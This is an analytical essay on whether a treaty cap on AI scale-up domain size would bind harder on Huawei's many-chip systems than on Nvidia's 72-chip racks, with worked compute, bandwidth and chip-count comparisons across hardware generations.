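# Whether caps on scale-up domains bind harder on a state that uses more chips in place of better ones

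## Scale-up domains and what it means for a cap to bind

An AI accelerator, or chip for short, is a processor for the arithmetic of neural networks. Companies that train and run large AI models need thousands of chips to work together, so they connect them in two layers. A very fast network joins the chips within each group, called a scale-up domain, and a slower network joins the groups. An international agreement on AI could limit the size of a scale-up domain by capping the number of chips in it, their combined compute or the bandwidth between them. No treaty contains such a cap, and little has been published about its likely effects, though some proposals come close by confining chips to small, isolated groups called pods.

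Such a cap would affect two companies that build computers differently. Nvidia, the leading US designer of AI chips, makes strong chips and joins 72 of them in its current rack, the NVL72. Huawei, its main Chinese rival, has weaker chips and joins more of them, 384 in the system it calls CloudMatrix 384. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, describes this as Huawei's broader strategy of using more chips to make up for weaker ones. The same limit might therefore burden China far more than the United States. Whether it would depends on what the fast network is useful for and on what counts as a burden.

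### Compute, memory and links

A packaged chip contains one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, and usually stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside them. Its compute is its peak rate of arithmetic, measured in petaFLOP/s (a thousand trillion operations per second). This rate depends on precision, the number of bits in each number; an Nvidia H100 handles 8-bit numbers (FP8) twice as fast as 16-bit ones (BF16). Memory holds the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Link bandwidth is the rate at which the chip sends data to other chips.

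For the GB300 generation of the NVL72, SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, lists 2.5 petaFLOP/s per chip at BF16, memory that delivers 8 terabytes a second (TB/s), and a link of 900 gigabytes a second (GB/s) to the other chips in the rack. For traffic that leaves the rack, Nvidia gives each chip 800 gigabits a second (100 GB/s). Bandwidth therefore falls by roughly a factor of nine at each step away from the logic die, from 8,000 GB/s for the chip's own memory to 900 for another chip in the rack and 100 for another rack. A die does no useful work while it waits for data. This is one reason for the low utilization, the share of peak compute that a real job achieves, in current systems. *Scaling Intelligence* (Tithi, Abuhatzera and colleagues, 2025) reports that it is often below half.

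The scale-up network connects the chips inside a rack, and the scale-out network connects the racks. The scale-up network is non-blocking, meaning that all 72 chips can send at full rate at once, whichever chips they address. According to Epoch AI, matching that rate between racks would take many more switches and cables, more power and more money, so Nvidia accepts a sharp drop in rate between racks and relies on software to keep the heaviest traffic within a rack. Delay also grows with distance. For the network that Meta built for clusters of more than 100,000 chips, *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) puts the delay between racks in the same zone at 7 times the delay within a rack, and the delay between buildings at 30 times.

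The size of a domain is a design choice, not a property of the chip. The cluster used in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) has B300 chips, which are from the same Blackwell Ultra generation as those in the GB300 rack, but its domains hold only eight chips each. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026) notes that some vendors now put thousands of chips in one domain.

The size of a scale-up domain depends on how it is defined. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, define a domain as a bounded set of endpoints that can reach one another under a common scheme of addressing, routing and management, which an inspector could probably count. But they also argue that its effective size is the number of chips over which the network sustains the bandwidth and delay that a given workload needs, so it varies by workload. A treaty would have to use something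 like the first definition, even though a domain's military or commercial value depends on its effective size.

### How a model is spread over chips

Large models do not fit on one chip, and one chip would take far too long to train them. Xu and colleagues calculate that Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, needs at least 13 H100 chips to hold its parameters, at least 102 to hold the working data for training, and about 18,500 to finish training in 60 days. Engineers divide the work among chips in four main ways, usually in combination.

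| Kind of parallelism | What each chip or group of chips holds | What travels between them | Network it usually runs on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A copy of the model (or a share of one) and its own portion of the training text | Corrections to the parameters, once per training step | Scale-out |
| Pipeline | A run of consecutive layers | Intermediate results, from one stage to the next | Mostly scale-out |
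| Tensor | A slice of every layer | Partial results, repeatedly within each layer | Scale-up |
| Expert | Some of the model's "experts" | Tokens, out to their experts and back | Scale-up where the group fits |

The last row applies to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and send each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few of them.

Tensor parallelism shows most clearly what the fast network buys. Xu and colleagues take eight chips that process 8,192 tokens of text with Llama 3.1 405B. In a single exchange of partial results each chip has to send about 470 megabytes. At 900 GB/s that takes half a millisecond; at 100 GB/s it takes 4.7. The model has 126 layers, and with two exchanges per layer the total comes to 0.13 seconds on the fast network and 1.2 seconds on the slow one. The arithmetic itself would keep eight GB300 chips busy for about a third of a second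 at peak. So on the slow network the chips would spend most of their time waiting. (These times are calculations from nameplate rates. Real systems fall short of those rates, and they also hide part of the traffic behind computation.)

Pipeline parallelism sends a comparable amount of data, 268 megabytes in the same example, but only when work passes from one stage to the next. Meta split the model into 16 stages for training, so a forward pass has 15 handovers, compared with some 250 tensor exchanges. Data parallelism moves large volumes of data, but rarely, and the chips can keep computing during the transfer. Si and colleagues report that at Meta, tensor traffic is often fully exposed, meaning the chips wait for it, while expert and pipeline traffic is partly hidden and data-parallel traffic is mostly hidden. *Scaling Intelligence* puts tensor parallelism on the fast network and data and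 pipeline parallelism on the slow one. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) makes the same division on AMD hardware and puts expert parallelism on the fast network.

Expert parallelism is the awkward case, and it matters most for large domains because a model may have hundreds of experts to spread out. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, Xu and colleagues estimate that a chip needs 117 to 235 GB/s to keep the exchange within a millisecond or less. That is more than the 100 GB/s available outside an Nvidia rack. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that Nvidia's software ignored rack boundaries and could scatter one group of experts over several racks, which pushed the traffic onto the slower network. Nvidia's engineers had to rewrite the placement so that each group stayed in one rack. Yet DeepSeek trained V3 with expert groups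 of 64 chips that spanned eight servers. Good engineering can therefore reduce the slowdown at the edge of a domain, and a job that crosses the edge still runs.

A big job also doesn't need a big domain. In the Llama example, groups of eight chips share each layer and 16 such groups make a pipeline, so one copy of the model occupies 128 chips. The whole run consists of about 145 copies that exchange corrections over the scale-out network. Meta reports that it used more than 16,000 H100s, yet the part of the work that most needed the fast network fits in a server of eight. The largest open models of 2026, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, gain more from a wide domain because they have experts, which Llama 3.1 does not.

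### When a cap binds, and on whom

Let *n* be the number of chips in a domain, *q* the compute of one chip and *b* its link bandwidth. The domain then has compute *nq* and aggregate bandwidth *nb*. For the GB300 rack, *n* is 72, *q* is 2.5 petaFLOP/s at BF16 and *b* is 0.9 TB/s, which gives 180 petaFLOP/s and about 65 TB/s.

Nvidia's specification sheet lists 360 petaFLOP/s and 130 TB/s for the same rack, twice as much in both cases. The bandwidth figure adds up both directions of each link. The compute figure is "sparse", meaning it assumes the chip can skip zeros that occur in a regular pattern, while a "dense" figure does not. Throughout, *q* means dense peak compute at a named precision, *b* means bandwidth in one direction, and a chip means one package, however many dies it holds. Nvidia announced its next rack, Rubin, as the NVL144, counting dies, and later renamed it NVL72, counting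 packages. A cap of 100 "chips" would therefore prohibit the rack if it counted dies but allow it if it counted packages.

If the network has bottlenecks, *nb* overstates what the domain can carry, because *b* is then only the rate at which a chip can push data into the network. In a non-blocking network, a chip can send at rate *b* to any other chip.

A cap binds a party when it stops that party from building the system it otherwise would. A limit of 50 chips per domain would bind the maker of a 72-chip rack, but a limit of 500 would not. The cap binds harder on the party that loses more, and the natural measure of loss is a share of what the party would have had without the cap. That baseline is a guess about a world without the treaty. Today's products are a fair stand-in for it, but using them misses the effect of a cap that allows current machines and blocks the ones a company plans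 to build next.

Under a limit *N* on the number of chips, the best domain a state can build has compute *Nq*, so a state with weaker chips has a proportionally lower maximum and can't compensate by raising *n* above *N*. A limit on *nq* gives every state the same maximum compute, though a state with weaker chips needs more of them to reach it.

### Three places to measure the loss

A loss of domain compute is the easiest loss to calculate but the least informative, since nobody wants a domain for its own sake. A developer wants to finish a training run by a certain date, or to serve a model to its users fast enough. A government presumably cares about the useful work that all the chips in the country, the national fleet, can do. The same cap can look severe when measured in a single domain and almost trivial when measured across the fleet.

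In a hypothetical example, state A builds each scale-up domain from 64 chips with 4 units of compute each, while state B uses 256 chips with 1 unit each. Both states' domains have 256 units of compute. If a treaty limits domains to 64 chips, A doesn't have to change anything, but B's domains shrink to 64 units, a loss of 75%.

Suppose next that B trains a model on 16,384 chips, which used to be in 64 domains of 256 chips and are now in 256 domains of 64. B has the same peak compute, but more of the traffic crosses the slow network, so utilization drops from 40% to 36% and the training run slows by 10%. Now suppose that B owns a million chips, and that a fifth of them do work of this sort while the rest run jobs that never needed more than 64 chips in a domain. The fleet as a whole loses a fifth of 10%, or 2%, of its output. All of these numbers are made up. A real dispute would be about the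 drop in utilization, which depends on the model, the software and the speed of the scale-out network.

The drop may be modest. Tithi and colleagues simulated the training of very large models on various networks and found diminishing returns from enlarging the domain once the traffic between experts fits inside it. But a small average drop can include a total loss on one job. If B has to serve a huge model with very quick replies, and 64 weak chips cannot hold the model or cannot answer in time, B cannot do that job at all. A state that cares a great deal about that job would be right to object to the cap.

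Fleet totals of peak compute don't show whether a cap binds, because they ignore how chips are grouped into domains. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100s that would supply the same peak compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million. Splitting every Huawei system into domains of eight chips would not change Huawei's figure. Measuring any loss across the fleet requires data on utilization, which is much harder to observe than a count of chips.

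### Two kinds of disguised freeze

A domain cap can hold capability still even if its wording is neutral between countries. Critics who make this point could mean two things, one of which is that the cap keeps the weaker state behind. A limit on the number of chips tends to do this. The state with better chips can keep raising chip quality, *q*, with each generation, while the state that relies on the number of chips, *n*, can no longer make up for weaker chips by adding more. The gap between them then persists or widens.

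They may also mean that the cap holds everyone at today's level. If a treaty fixed domain compute at the 180 petaFLOP/s of a GB300 rack, a chip twice as fast would halve the number of chips allowed in a domain, and no state could build a more powerful one. This treats both parties alike but could still be unacceptable to either. Some people would welcome such a freeze, and it would not be deceptive if the treaty stated it explicitly.

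The two complaints are hard to answer together. Letting the ceiling rise with the best available chip answers the second complaint but revives the first, because the best available chip is American. A fixed ceiling on compute does the reverse. Either ceiling directly freezes only the domain, and it limits capability only to the extent that jobs cannot make up for smaller domains by using more of them.

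## A chip-count cap on Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 closely resemble the systems of States A and B in the made-up example, except that Huawei's system has more total compute than Nvidia's. A cap on the number of chips per domain could take that lead away.

### The two systems

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine that fills 16 racks. Twelve of them hold 48 nodes with eight Ascend 910 chips each, and the other four hold only switches. Every node has seven switch chips on its board, each connected to 16 second-tier switch chips in the switch racks. The links leaving a node carry as much as the links inside it, so the network is non-blocking. Huawei's engineers report that bandwidth is less than 3% lower between nodes than within one, and that the extra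 delay is under a microsecond. The 384 chips would therefore count as one domain under almost any definition. The switches also seem to limit the machine's size, because each second-tier switch chip has 48 ports, one per node. A 49th node would need bigger switches or a third tier.

Huawei sells the CloudMatrix 384 hardware as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD. In his speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Eric Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the company had deployed more than 300 of them. If all were full size, they would contain at least 115,000 chips.

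The system and chip figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, which relies on estimates by SemiAnalysis. The last column is calculated from those figures.

| | NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | One Blackwell chip | One Ascend 910C | Ascends needed to match an NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (dense BF16) | 180 petaFLOP/s | 300 petaFLOP/s | 2.5 petaFLOP/s | 0.78 petaFLOP/s | about 230 |
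| Memory | 13.8 TB | 49.2 TB | 192 GB | 128 GB | 108 |
| Memory bandwidth | 576 TB/s | 1,229 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s | 180 |
| Link bandwidth | 65 TB/s | 134 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 0.35 TB/s | about 185 |
| Power, whole system | 145 kW | 559 kW | | | |

The chip-quality ratio, the compute of one Ascend divided by that of one Blackwell chip, is 0.78 / 2.5, or 0.31. Dividing 72 by this ratio gives the break-even count, the number of Ascends whose combined compute equals an NVL72's. The result is 230.4, so at least 231 Ascends are needed to match an NVL72.

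The SemiAnalysis estimate for the Ascend agrees with Eric Xu's claim of "up to" 300 petaFLOP/s for 384 chips, though Xu did not name a precision. Huawei's engineers offer an indirect check. They report that a chip processes 6,688 prompt tokens a second, or 4.45 tokens a second for each trillion operations per second of compute. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a peak of about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second. If the chip runs 16-bit numbers at half that rate, as the H100 does, it has 0.75 petaFLOP/s at BF16. The ratio would then be 0.30 and the break-even count 240, which changes the comparison very little. Nvidia's newer GB300 rack also has 72 chips and has the same BF16 compute as the GB200 rack, so the comparison holds for both.

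### Losses under five caps

Suppose a treaty limits every domain to a fixed number of chips, and each company fills its domains to the limit or keeps its present design if that has fewer chips. Compute is given in petaFLOP/s at dense BF16.

| Cap (chips per domain) | Huawei compute | Huawei loss | Nvidia compute | Nvidia loss | Huawei's compute as a multiple of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
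| 384 | 300 | 0% | 180 | 0% | 1.67 |
| 230 | 180 | 40% | 180 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 128 | 100 | 67% | 180 | 0% | 0.56 |
| 72 | 56 | 81% | 180 | 0% | 0.31 |
| 36 | 28 | 91% | 90 | 50% | 0.31 |

Any cap from 72 to 383 chips binds only Huawei. At 72, Huawei loses more than four fifths of its domain compute. A cap of 230 would give the two domains equal compute, and a negotiator might offer it as a fair compromise for that reason. But Huawei would lose 40% of its domain compute and Nvidia none, so whether the cap is fair depends on whether one compares the compute each has left or the compute each gives up.

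Tightening the cap from 72 chips to 36 halves what each side has left. Nvidia loses more in absolute terms, 90 petaFLOP/s against Huawei's 28. A US negotiator could truthfully say that this last step takes the same share from both sides, but that would leave out what Huawei had already lost.

Huawei's losses could be slightly larger than the table shows. Its nodes hold eight chips, so without a redesign a cap of 230 chips would limit a domain to 224, and a cap of 36 would limit it to 32.

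The break-even counts in the earlier table show that compute is Huawei's weakest point. With 128 chips, Huawei's domain would have 16.4 TB of memory, more than an NVL72, but only 56% of its compute. With 72 chips, it would have 67% of the NVL72's memory and 40% of its memory bandwidth. A job that needs a lot of memory but little arithmetic would lose less performance under the cap than the compute figures suggest.

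As with state B, total compute would not change, because the owner of a CloudMatrix 384 could comply with a cap of 72 by dividing it into five domains of 72 chips and one of 24.

### Why the ratio stops moving

The last two rows of the table have the same ratio, 0.31, and so would every row below them. Let Huawei's preferred domain have *n*<sub>H</sub> chips, each with compute *q*<sub>H</sub>, and Nvidia's have *n*<sub>N</sub> chips, each with compute *q*<sub>N</sub>. Under a cap of *N* chips, each company uses the smaller of *N* and its preferred number. Since *n*<sub>H</sub> is larger than *n*<sub>N</sub>, there are three ranges of *N* to consider.

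- If *N* is at least *n*<sub>H</sub>, the cap binds neither company, and the ratio of Huawei's domain compute to Nvidia's is *n*<sub>H</sub>*q*<sub>H</sub> / *n*<sub>N</sub>*q*<sub>N</sub>, which is 1.67 here.
- If *N* lies between *n*<sub>N</sub> and *n*<sub>H</sub>, the ratio is *Nq*<sub>H</sub> / *n*<sub>N</sub>*q*<sub>N</sub>. It falls in a straight line as the cap tightens and passes 1 at the break-even count.
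- If *N* is at most *n*<sub>N</sub>, the ratio is *Nq*<sub>H</sub> / *Nq*<sub>N</sub>. The *N* cancels and leaves *q*<sub>H</sub> / *q*<sub>N</sub>, the chip-quality ratio.

Once the cap binds both companies, the ratio of compute between their domains equals the ratio between their individual chips, whatever the number in the treaty. Huawei's compute relative to Nvidia's falls from 1.67 to 0.31. That is a factor of 5.3, or 384 divided by 72, which is the advantage in chip count that the cap removes. The cap removes the same factor from Huawei's relative memory, bandwidth and anything else that adds up chip by chip.

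A company that the cap binds loses 1 − *N*/*n* of its domain compute, whatever the value of *q*. Huawei's 81% loss is 1 − 72/384, so it holds even if the SemiAnalysis figures for the Ascend's speed are wrong.

The chip-quality ratio, in contrast, depends on precision. With 8-bit numbers it is about 0.30, since SemiAnalysis lists 5,000 trillion operations a second for the GB200's chip. With 4-bit numbers that chip reaches 10,000, but the Ascend handles only 16-bit and 8-bit formats, so it would do the same work at its 8-bit rate of 1,500. The ratio is then 0.15 and the break-even count is 480 chips, more than a CloudMatrix 384 contains. For a developer who can run a model in 4-bit numbers, Huawei's system is therefore behind even without a cap, with 576 petaFLOP/s against 720. The GB300 rack raises the dense 4-bit figure to 1,080 petaFLOP/s, according to NVIDIA, which raises the break-even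 count to 720 chips.

Under a cap of 72 chips, Huawei could get back to 300 petaFLOP/s only with a chip of about 4.2 petaFLOP/s, more than five times as fast as the 910C. US export controls also limit chip quality, by keeping advanced manufacturing out of Huawei's reach. A count cap would therefore reinforce the controls even if its text never mentioned them, which is the strongest ground for a Chinese complaint that the cap is a disguised freeze.

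### What Huawei pays for its extra chips

Huawei's leaders present large domains as a response to those controls. Eric Xu said that the Chinese mainland would lag in chip manufacturing "for a relatively long time", and that Huawei, without access to advanced processes, had decided to seek "breakthroughs by combining chips". Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had made a similar argument in a June 2025 interview with the *People's Daily*. According to Fortune (2025), he suggested that Huawei's chips were still a generation behind American ones. Asia Times reports that he said clustering could bring results level with the most advanced in the world, and Capacity quotes his phrase "group computing to make up for single-chip limitations". David Wang, Huawei's rotating chairman in September 2026, called such systems "an inevitable choice" for very large data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *Huawei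 Steps Up AI Chip Race With 11 New Chips* (2026).

These are a company's statements about its own products, and they also conflate two kinds of system. Eric Xu's plan includes both SuperPoDs, which are scale-up domains, and SuperClusters, which join many SuperPoDs over a scale-out network. A domain cap would shrink the SuperPoDs but would not limit the number of chips in a SuperCluster, so Huawei could still pursue part of the strategy.

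Even without a treaty, combining chips has drawbacks for Huawei, the most visible of which is higher power use. The CloudMatrix 384 draws 3.9 times as much power as an NVL72, and 2.3 times as much per unit of compute. At that rate, the 230 Ascends that match an NVL72 draw about 335 kW, 190 kW more than the Nvidia rack. Tom's Hardware reports that electricity in some Chinese regions cost $56 per megawatt-hour in 2025. At that price, the extra power would cost roughly $93,000 a year at continuous full load, which is probably a minor expense for the system's owner. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) argue in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, written for SemiAnalysis, that China is short of silicon but has ample power.

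The need for extra silicon is harder to dismiss. To match one NVL72, which has 144 compute dies, Huawei needs 460 compute dies and 1,840 stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Patel and colleagues report that most of the dies in Huawei's recent chips came from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, through an intermediary and in breach of US sanctions, and that most of the memory came from Samsung. Export controls therefore also put pressure on the supply of extra chips.

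Huawei also needs optical modules to connect its chips, because they are spread across 16 racks. These modules turn electrical signals into light and back. Nvidia can use copper because its 72 chips sit in one rack. Patel and colleagues count 6,912 modules in one Huawei system, each rated at 400 gigabits a second, and say the vast majority serve the scale-up network. (Tom's Hardware gives the rating as 800 gigabits, but 400 fits the chip's link bandwidth better, since seven 400-gigabit links make 2,800 gigabits a second, or 350 GB/s.) The modules also use a good deal of power. Heute's *Huawei zeigt KI-Supercomputer mit 4.096 Prozessoren* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that, in its coming Atlas 960E, about 5,500 optical units of a new type will replace some 48,000 conventional modules and save more than 550 kW. That is about as much power as a whole CloudMatrix 384 uses.

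More parts also mean more failures. If each module ran for an assumed average of a million hours before failing, a system with 6,912 of them would lose one about every six days. Eric Xu said in his speech that copper cables can connect two cabinets at most, and that existing optical cables reach further but are not reliable enough. He claimed that Huawei had made its optical links 100 times more reliable for the next generation, but he gave no failure rates.

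Nvidia turned down the same trade. In 2022 it announced a domain of 256 H100s, but according to Patel and colleagues it never put the system into production because the optical modules and two-tier network made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. With stronger chips, Nvidia could settle for a smaller domain. It loses nothing under a cap of 72 chips because of that decision, but this may change, since its later plans include larger domains.

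A cap would also spare Huawei some of these costs. At the current 32 chips per rack, 64 Ascends fill two racks, which Eric Xu says is as far as copper reaches. A domain of that size might not need optical modules in its scale-up network, and it would be cheaper to operate and easier to keep running. But the owner would need a better scale-out network to carry the traffic that used to stay inside the domain. No published estimate compares the savings with the extra cost, but a buyer's net loss is likely to be smaller than the 81% loss of domain compute.

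### Dies and packages

The Ascend 910C and the Blackwell chip each contain two compute dies, so the CloudMatrix 384 has 768 dies and the NVL72 has 144. Counting dies and doubling every cap in the table would give the same results. But if a treaty set a limit of 72 chips without defining "chip", counting dies instead of packages would raise Huawei's loss from 81% to 91% and Nvidia's from zero to 50%.

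Companies do not use the word "chip" consistently. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2025 that the four largest US cloud companies had bought 1.3 million of the previous generation's chips in its peak year. Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025) reports that they had bought 1.8 million Blackwell packages, containing 3.6 million dies, so far that year. Growth since the peak year is 38% if you compare the old chips with Blackwell packages and 177% if you compare them with Blackwell dies. Huawei's engineers also switch units. They count 384 packages in the system, but the 320 processors they spread DeepSeek-R1 over are dies, which come in 160 packages.

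Product names are even less safe as a legal unit. When Nvidia returned to counting packages for its Rubin rack, Dion Harris, one of its directors, said the company was "just being consistent" with its practice for Blackwell, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). The meaning of NVL576 has changed more. In March 2025 it meant 144 packages with four dies each, according to *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025). A year later it meant eight racks with 72 packages each, according to the same analysts' *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (2026). If a treaty had allowed domains "up to NVL576", its limit would have risen from 144 packages to 576 without an amendment.

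Even if a cap on packages is carefully defined, a company can raise its domain compute by putting more dies in each package. Nvidia presented Rubin Ultra in March 2025 as a package of four dies with twice the compute of the two-die Rubin. A domain of 72 Rubin Ultra packages would satisfy a 72-package cap but have twice the compute of a domain of 72 Rubin packages. Huawei could try the same approach. An Ascend die has about 0.39 petaFLOP/s, so a package of seven would have slightly more compute than a Blackwell chip, and 72 such packages would slightly exceed an NVL72. But it is doubtful that Huawei could manufacture a seven-die package, as Patel and colleagues expected even the four-die Rubin Ultra to need a base larger than the industry's standard size limits allow.

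Counting dies would close this route but penalize companies that build with small ones. AMD's MI300X has eight compute dies in a package, so an ordinary server with eight packages would use 64 dies of a 72-die allowance, while Nvidia could fit 36 of its two-die packages into the same allowance. The treaty would also have to specify which dies count, since Rubin has separate input/output dies alongside its compute dies. A die cap would encourage every company to make each die as large and fast as possible, which favours whoever has the most advanced manufacturing. It would not change the comparison between Huawei and Nvidia, because an Ascend die has 0.31 of the compute of a Blackwell die, the same ratio as for the packages.

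## The same cap on the next generation: Ascend 950 and 960 against Rubin

Huawei has since moved to the Ascend 950 and Nvidia to Rubin, and both companies have announced successors. On paper, Huawei's new domains hold thousands of chips, while Nvidia's still hold 72. A cap of 72 chips, which cut a CloudMatrix 384's domain compute by 81%, would cut that of an 8,192-chip domain by 99%. The actual loss depends on which of Huawei's announced sizes exist and how well such a large network works.

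### How big an Atlas 950 is

Huawei calls its Ascend 950 system the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. According to Techzine, an IT news site, the full version has 8,192 chips in 128 compute cabinets, plus 32 communication cabinets, and takes up about 1,000 square metres. Techzine puts its compute at 8 exaFLOP/s (8,000 petaFLOP/s), which is consistent with the chip's FP8 rate.

The machine that Huawei showed at a Shanghai conference in July 2026 was an eighth of that size. According to 陶 (2026), in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*, it had 1,024 chips in 16 cabinets and supplied 1 exaFLOP/s at FP8 or 2 at FP4 (4-bit numbers), with room to expand to 8,192 chips. Huawei calls the system "the largest SuperPoD" on its product page, but lists only configurations of 64 or 1,024 chips there. Techzine put the commercial launch in the last quarter of 2026, while Global Times (2026) reports Huawei's statement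 in September that the system was already in large-scale commercial use. Neither report establishes that a customer runs one with 8,192 chips, the maximum that Huawei advertises.

The product page also gives slightly lower speeds than the roadmap Huawei presented in 2025, as recorded in Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. Its figures for a 64-chip cabinet work out to 1.78 petaFLOP/s per chip at FP4 and 0.92 at FP8, compared with 2 and 1 in the roadmap. Link bandwidth works out to 0.84 TB/s per chip in one direction, compared with 1 TB/s in the roadmap, whose figure of 2 TB/s probably covers both directions. At the product page's rates, 8,192 chips would reach 7.5 exaFLOP/s at FP8, about 6% below the headline figure.

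The Ascend 950 is slower than the 910C at 16-bit arithmetic. Its product page implies 0.49 petaFLOP/s at BF16, against 0.78 for the 910C. Epoch AI reports that Huawei shrank the two compute dies from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400, probably because smaller dies have fewer defects at SMIC, the Chinese foundry that Huawei increasingly depends on. The 950 therefore has 60% of its predecessor's compute silicon and 62% of its BF16 compute. It gains a 4-bit format, which the 910C lacked. For work that needs 16-bit numbers, matching even the old Blackwell rack takes about 370 Ascend 950s, up from 231 910Cs.

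### The Ascend 960 and the plan for 15,488 chips

In September 2026 Huawei presented the Atlas 960E, a system for its next chip, the Ascend 960. The company's press release, carried by newswit as *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), lists up to 4,096 chips, 8 exaFLOP/s at FP8 and 16 at FP4. That is 3.9 petaFLOP/s per chip at FP4, twice the 950's headline rate, so the new system would match a full Atlas 950 with half the chips. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that the system has a petabyte of high-bandwidth memory, and that Huawei plans the first version of the chip, the 960DT, for the first quarter of 2027. NDTV Profit reports that this is three quarters ahead of the original schedule.

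A year earlier, Huawei had promised a much larger Atlas 960 SuperPoD, with 15,488 chips (TechNode, 2025). It isn't clear whether the 4,096-chip system replaces it. NDTV Profit calls the new machine simply the Atlas 960 and says a SuperPoD can now connect as many as 4,000 processors, which suggests that it does. But *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD* (2026), a Russian report of the same event, still gives 15,488 chips in 220 racks. It also puts the limit of the new optical technology at 4,000 processors per SuperPoD, so the larger number may be left over from the 2025 plan. The "E" in the new product's name could also mean that it is one of several variants. It is reasonable to use 4,096 as the baseline and treat 15,488 as a plan that Huawei may or may not carry out.

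If 4,096 is the new maximum, Huawei has responded to a better chip by halving its largest domain. This suggests that Huawei would need large domains less if its chips improved, which matters for a treaty that caps them.

Huawei's performance claim for the new system is hard to use because the size of the baseline is unclear. NDTV Profit reports 2.3 times the training performance and 2.5 times the inference performance (running a finished model) of the Atlas 950 on models with 10 trillion parameters. If the baseline were 8,192 of the older chips, total compute would be equal and such a gain would be surprising. If it were the 1,024-chip machine, the new system would have eight times the compute and the gain would be disappointing. A comparison between equal numbers of chips makes the most sense, since each new chip is about twice as fast as the older one.

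### Nvidia's plans beyond 72 chips

Nvidia's Rubin rack keeps 72 chips in one domain and doubles each chip's link bandwidth to 1.8 TB/s. According to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC*, Nvidia makes more than 1,000 of these racks a month, and Amazon and Google Cloud already run them in production.

The following chip, Rubin Ultra, is supposed to come in domains of 144 and 576 chips (the NVL576). Epoch AI expects that the generation after that, Feynman, could reach 1,152 chips in eight racks. But in July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber, the rack designed for 144 chips, had slipped by more than a year to 2028 because a large circuit board that connects its parts was proving hard to manufacture. The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* adds that SemiAnalysis expected the NVL576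 to be late too, or to appear only in small numbers. Nvidia reportedly cancelled a fallback that joined two 72-chip racks, after cloud companies disliked its layout and the work of operating it. According to James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, this leaves Nvidia with no proven way to take Rubin Ultra beyond its current rack.

Nvidia disputes the reported Kyber delay and said its product roadmap had not changed, according to TechNews 科技新報's *SemiAnalysis 再爆 Kyber 延後，輝達否認* (2026). About a week later, Nvidia repeated that "our roadmap is intact", but its chief executive did not address the reported delay, according to Shilov's *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (2026).

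More recent announcements give no sign of a larger domain, though they do not settle the matter. The products that MarketBeat describes still use the 72-chip rack. The DSX POD packs seven Rubin racks into a prefabricated unit, for a total of 504 chips in seven separate domains. Kyber Galaxy is a 72-chip Rubin system redesigned for use in orbit and, despite its name, is unrelated to the delayed rack. So Nvidia's domain will probably still have 72 chips in 2027.

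### The gap per chip and the break-even count

Epoch AI puts Nvidia's per-chip advantage in FP4 at 6.75 times today and expects it to be about 17.5 times next year. The first figure is the B300's 13.5 petaFLOP/s divided by the Ascend 950's 2. The chip in Nvidia's GB300 rack is slightly faster, at 15 petaFLOP/s, which would make the gap 7.5 times. The second figure matches Rubin's 35 petaFLOP/s divided by the Ascend 950's 2.

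Both rates are therefore for 4-bit precision, although Huawei uses the MXFP4 format and Nvidia its own NVFP4. The comparison is less certain on sparsity, because Epoch AI compares chips by dense rates and Huawei's product page does not label its figures as dense or sparse. If they are sparse, Huawei's dense rates would be half those figures and every gap would be twice as wide.

Rubin's 35 petaFLOP/s is 17.5 times the Ascend 950's 2, so matching one rack of 72 Rubin chips takes 72 × 17.5 = 1,260 Ascend 950s. Nvidia's headline figure for Rubin is 50 petaFLOP/s for inference, which raises the count to 1,800. The lower figure is the safer basis, since the 50 appears to rely on compression in the hardware and may not be a plain dense rate. The table extends the calculation to other pairs of chips, using 1.5 petaFLOP/s for the 910C (its 8-bit rate), 2 for the 950 and 3.9 for the 960.

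| Nvidia rack | FP4 compute (petaFLOP/s) | Ascend 910Cs to match it | Ascend 950s | Ascend 960s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 NVL72 | 1,080 | 720 | 540 | about 280 |
| Rubin NVL72, at 35 per chip | 2,520 | 1,680 | 1,260 | about 650 |
| Rubin NVL72, at 50 per chip | 3,600 | 2,400 | 1,800 | about 920 |

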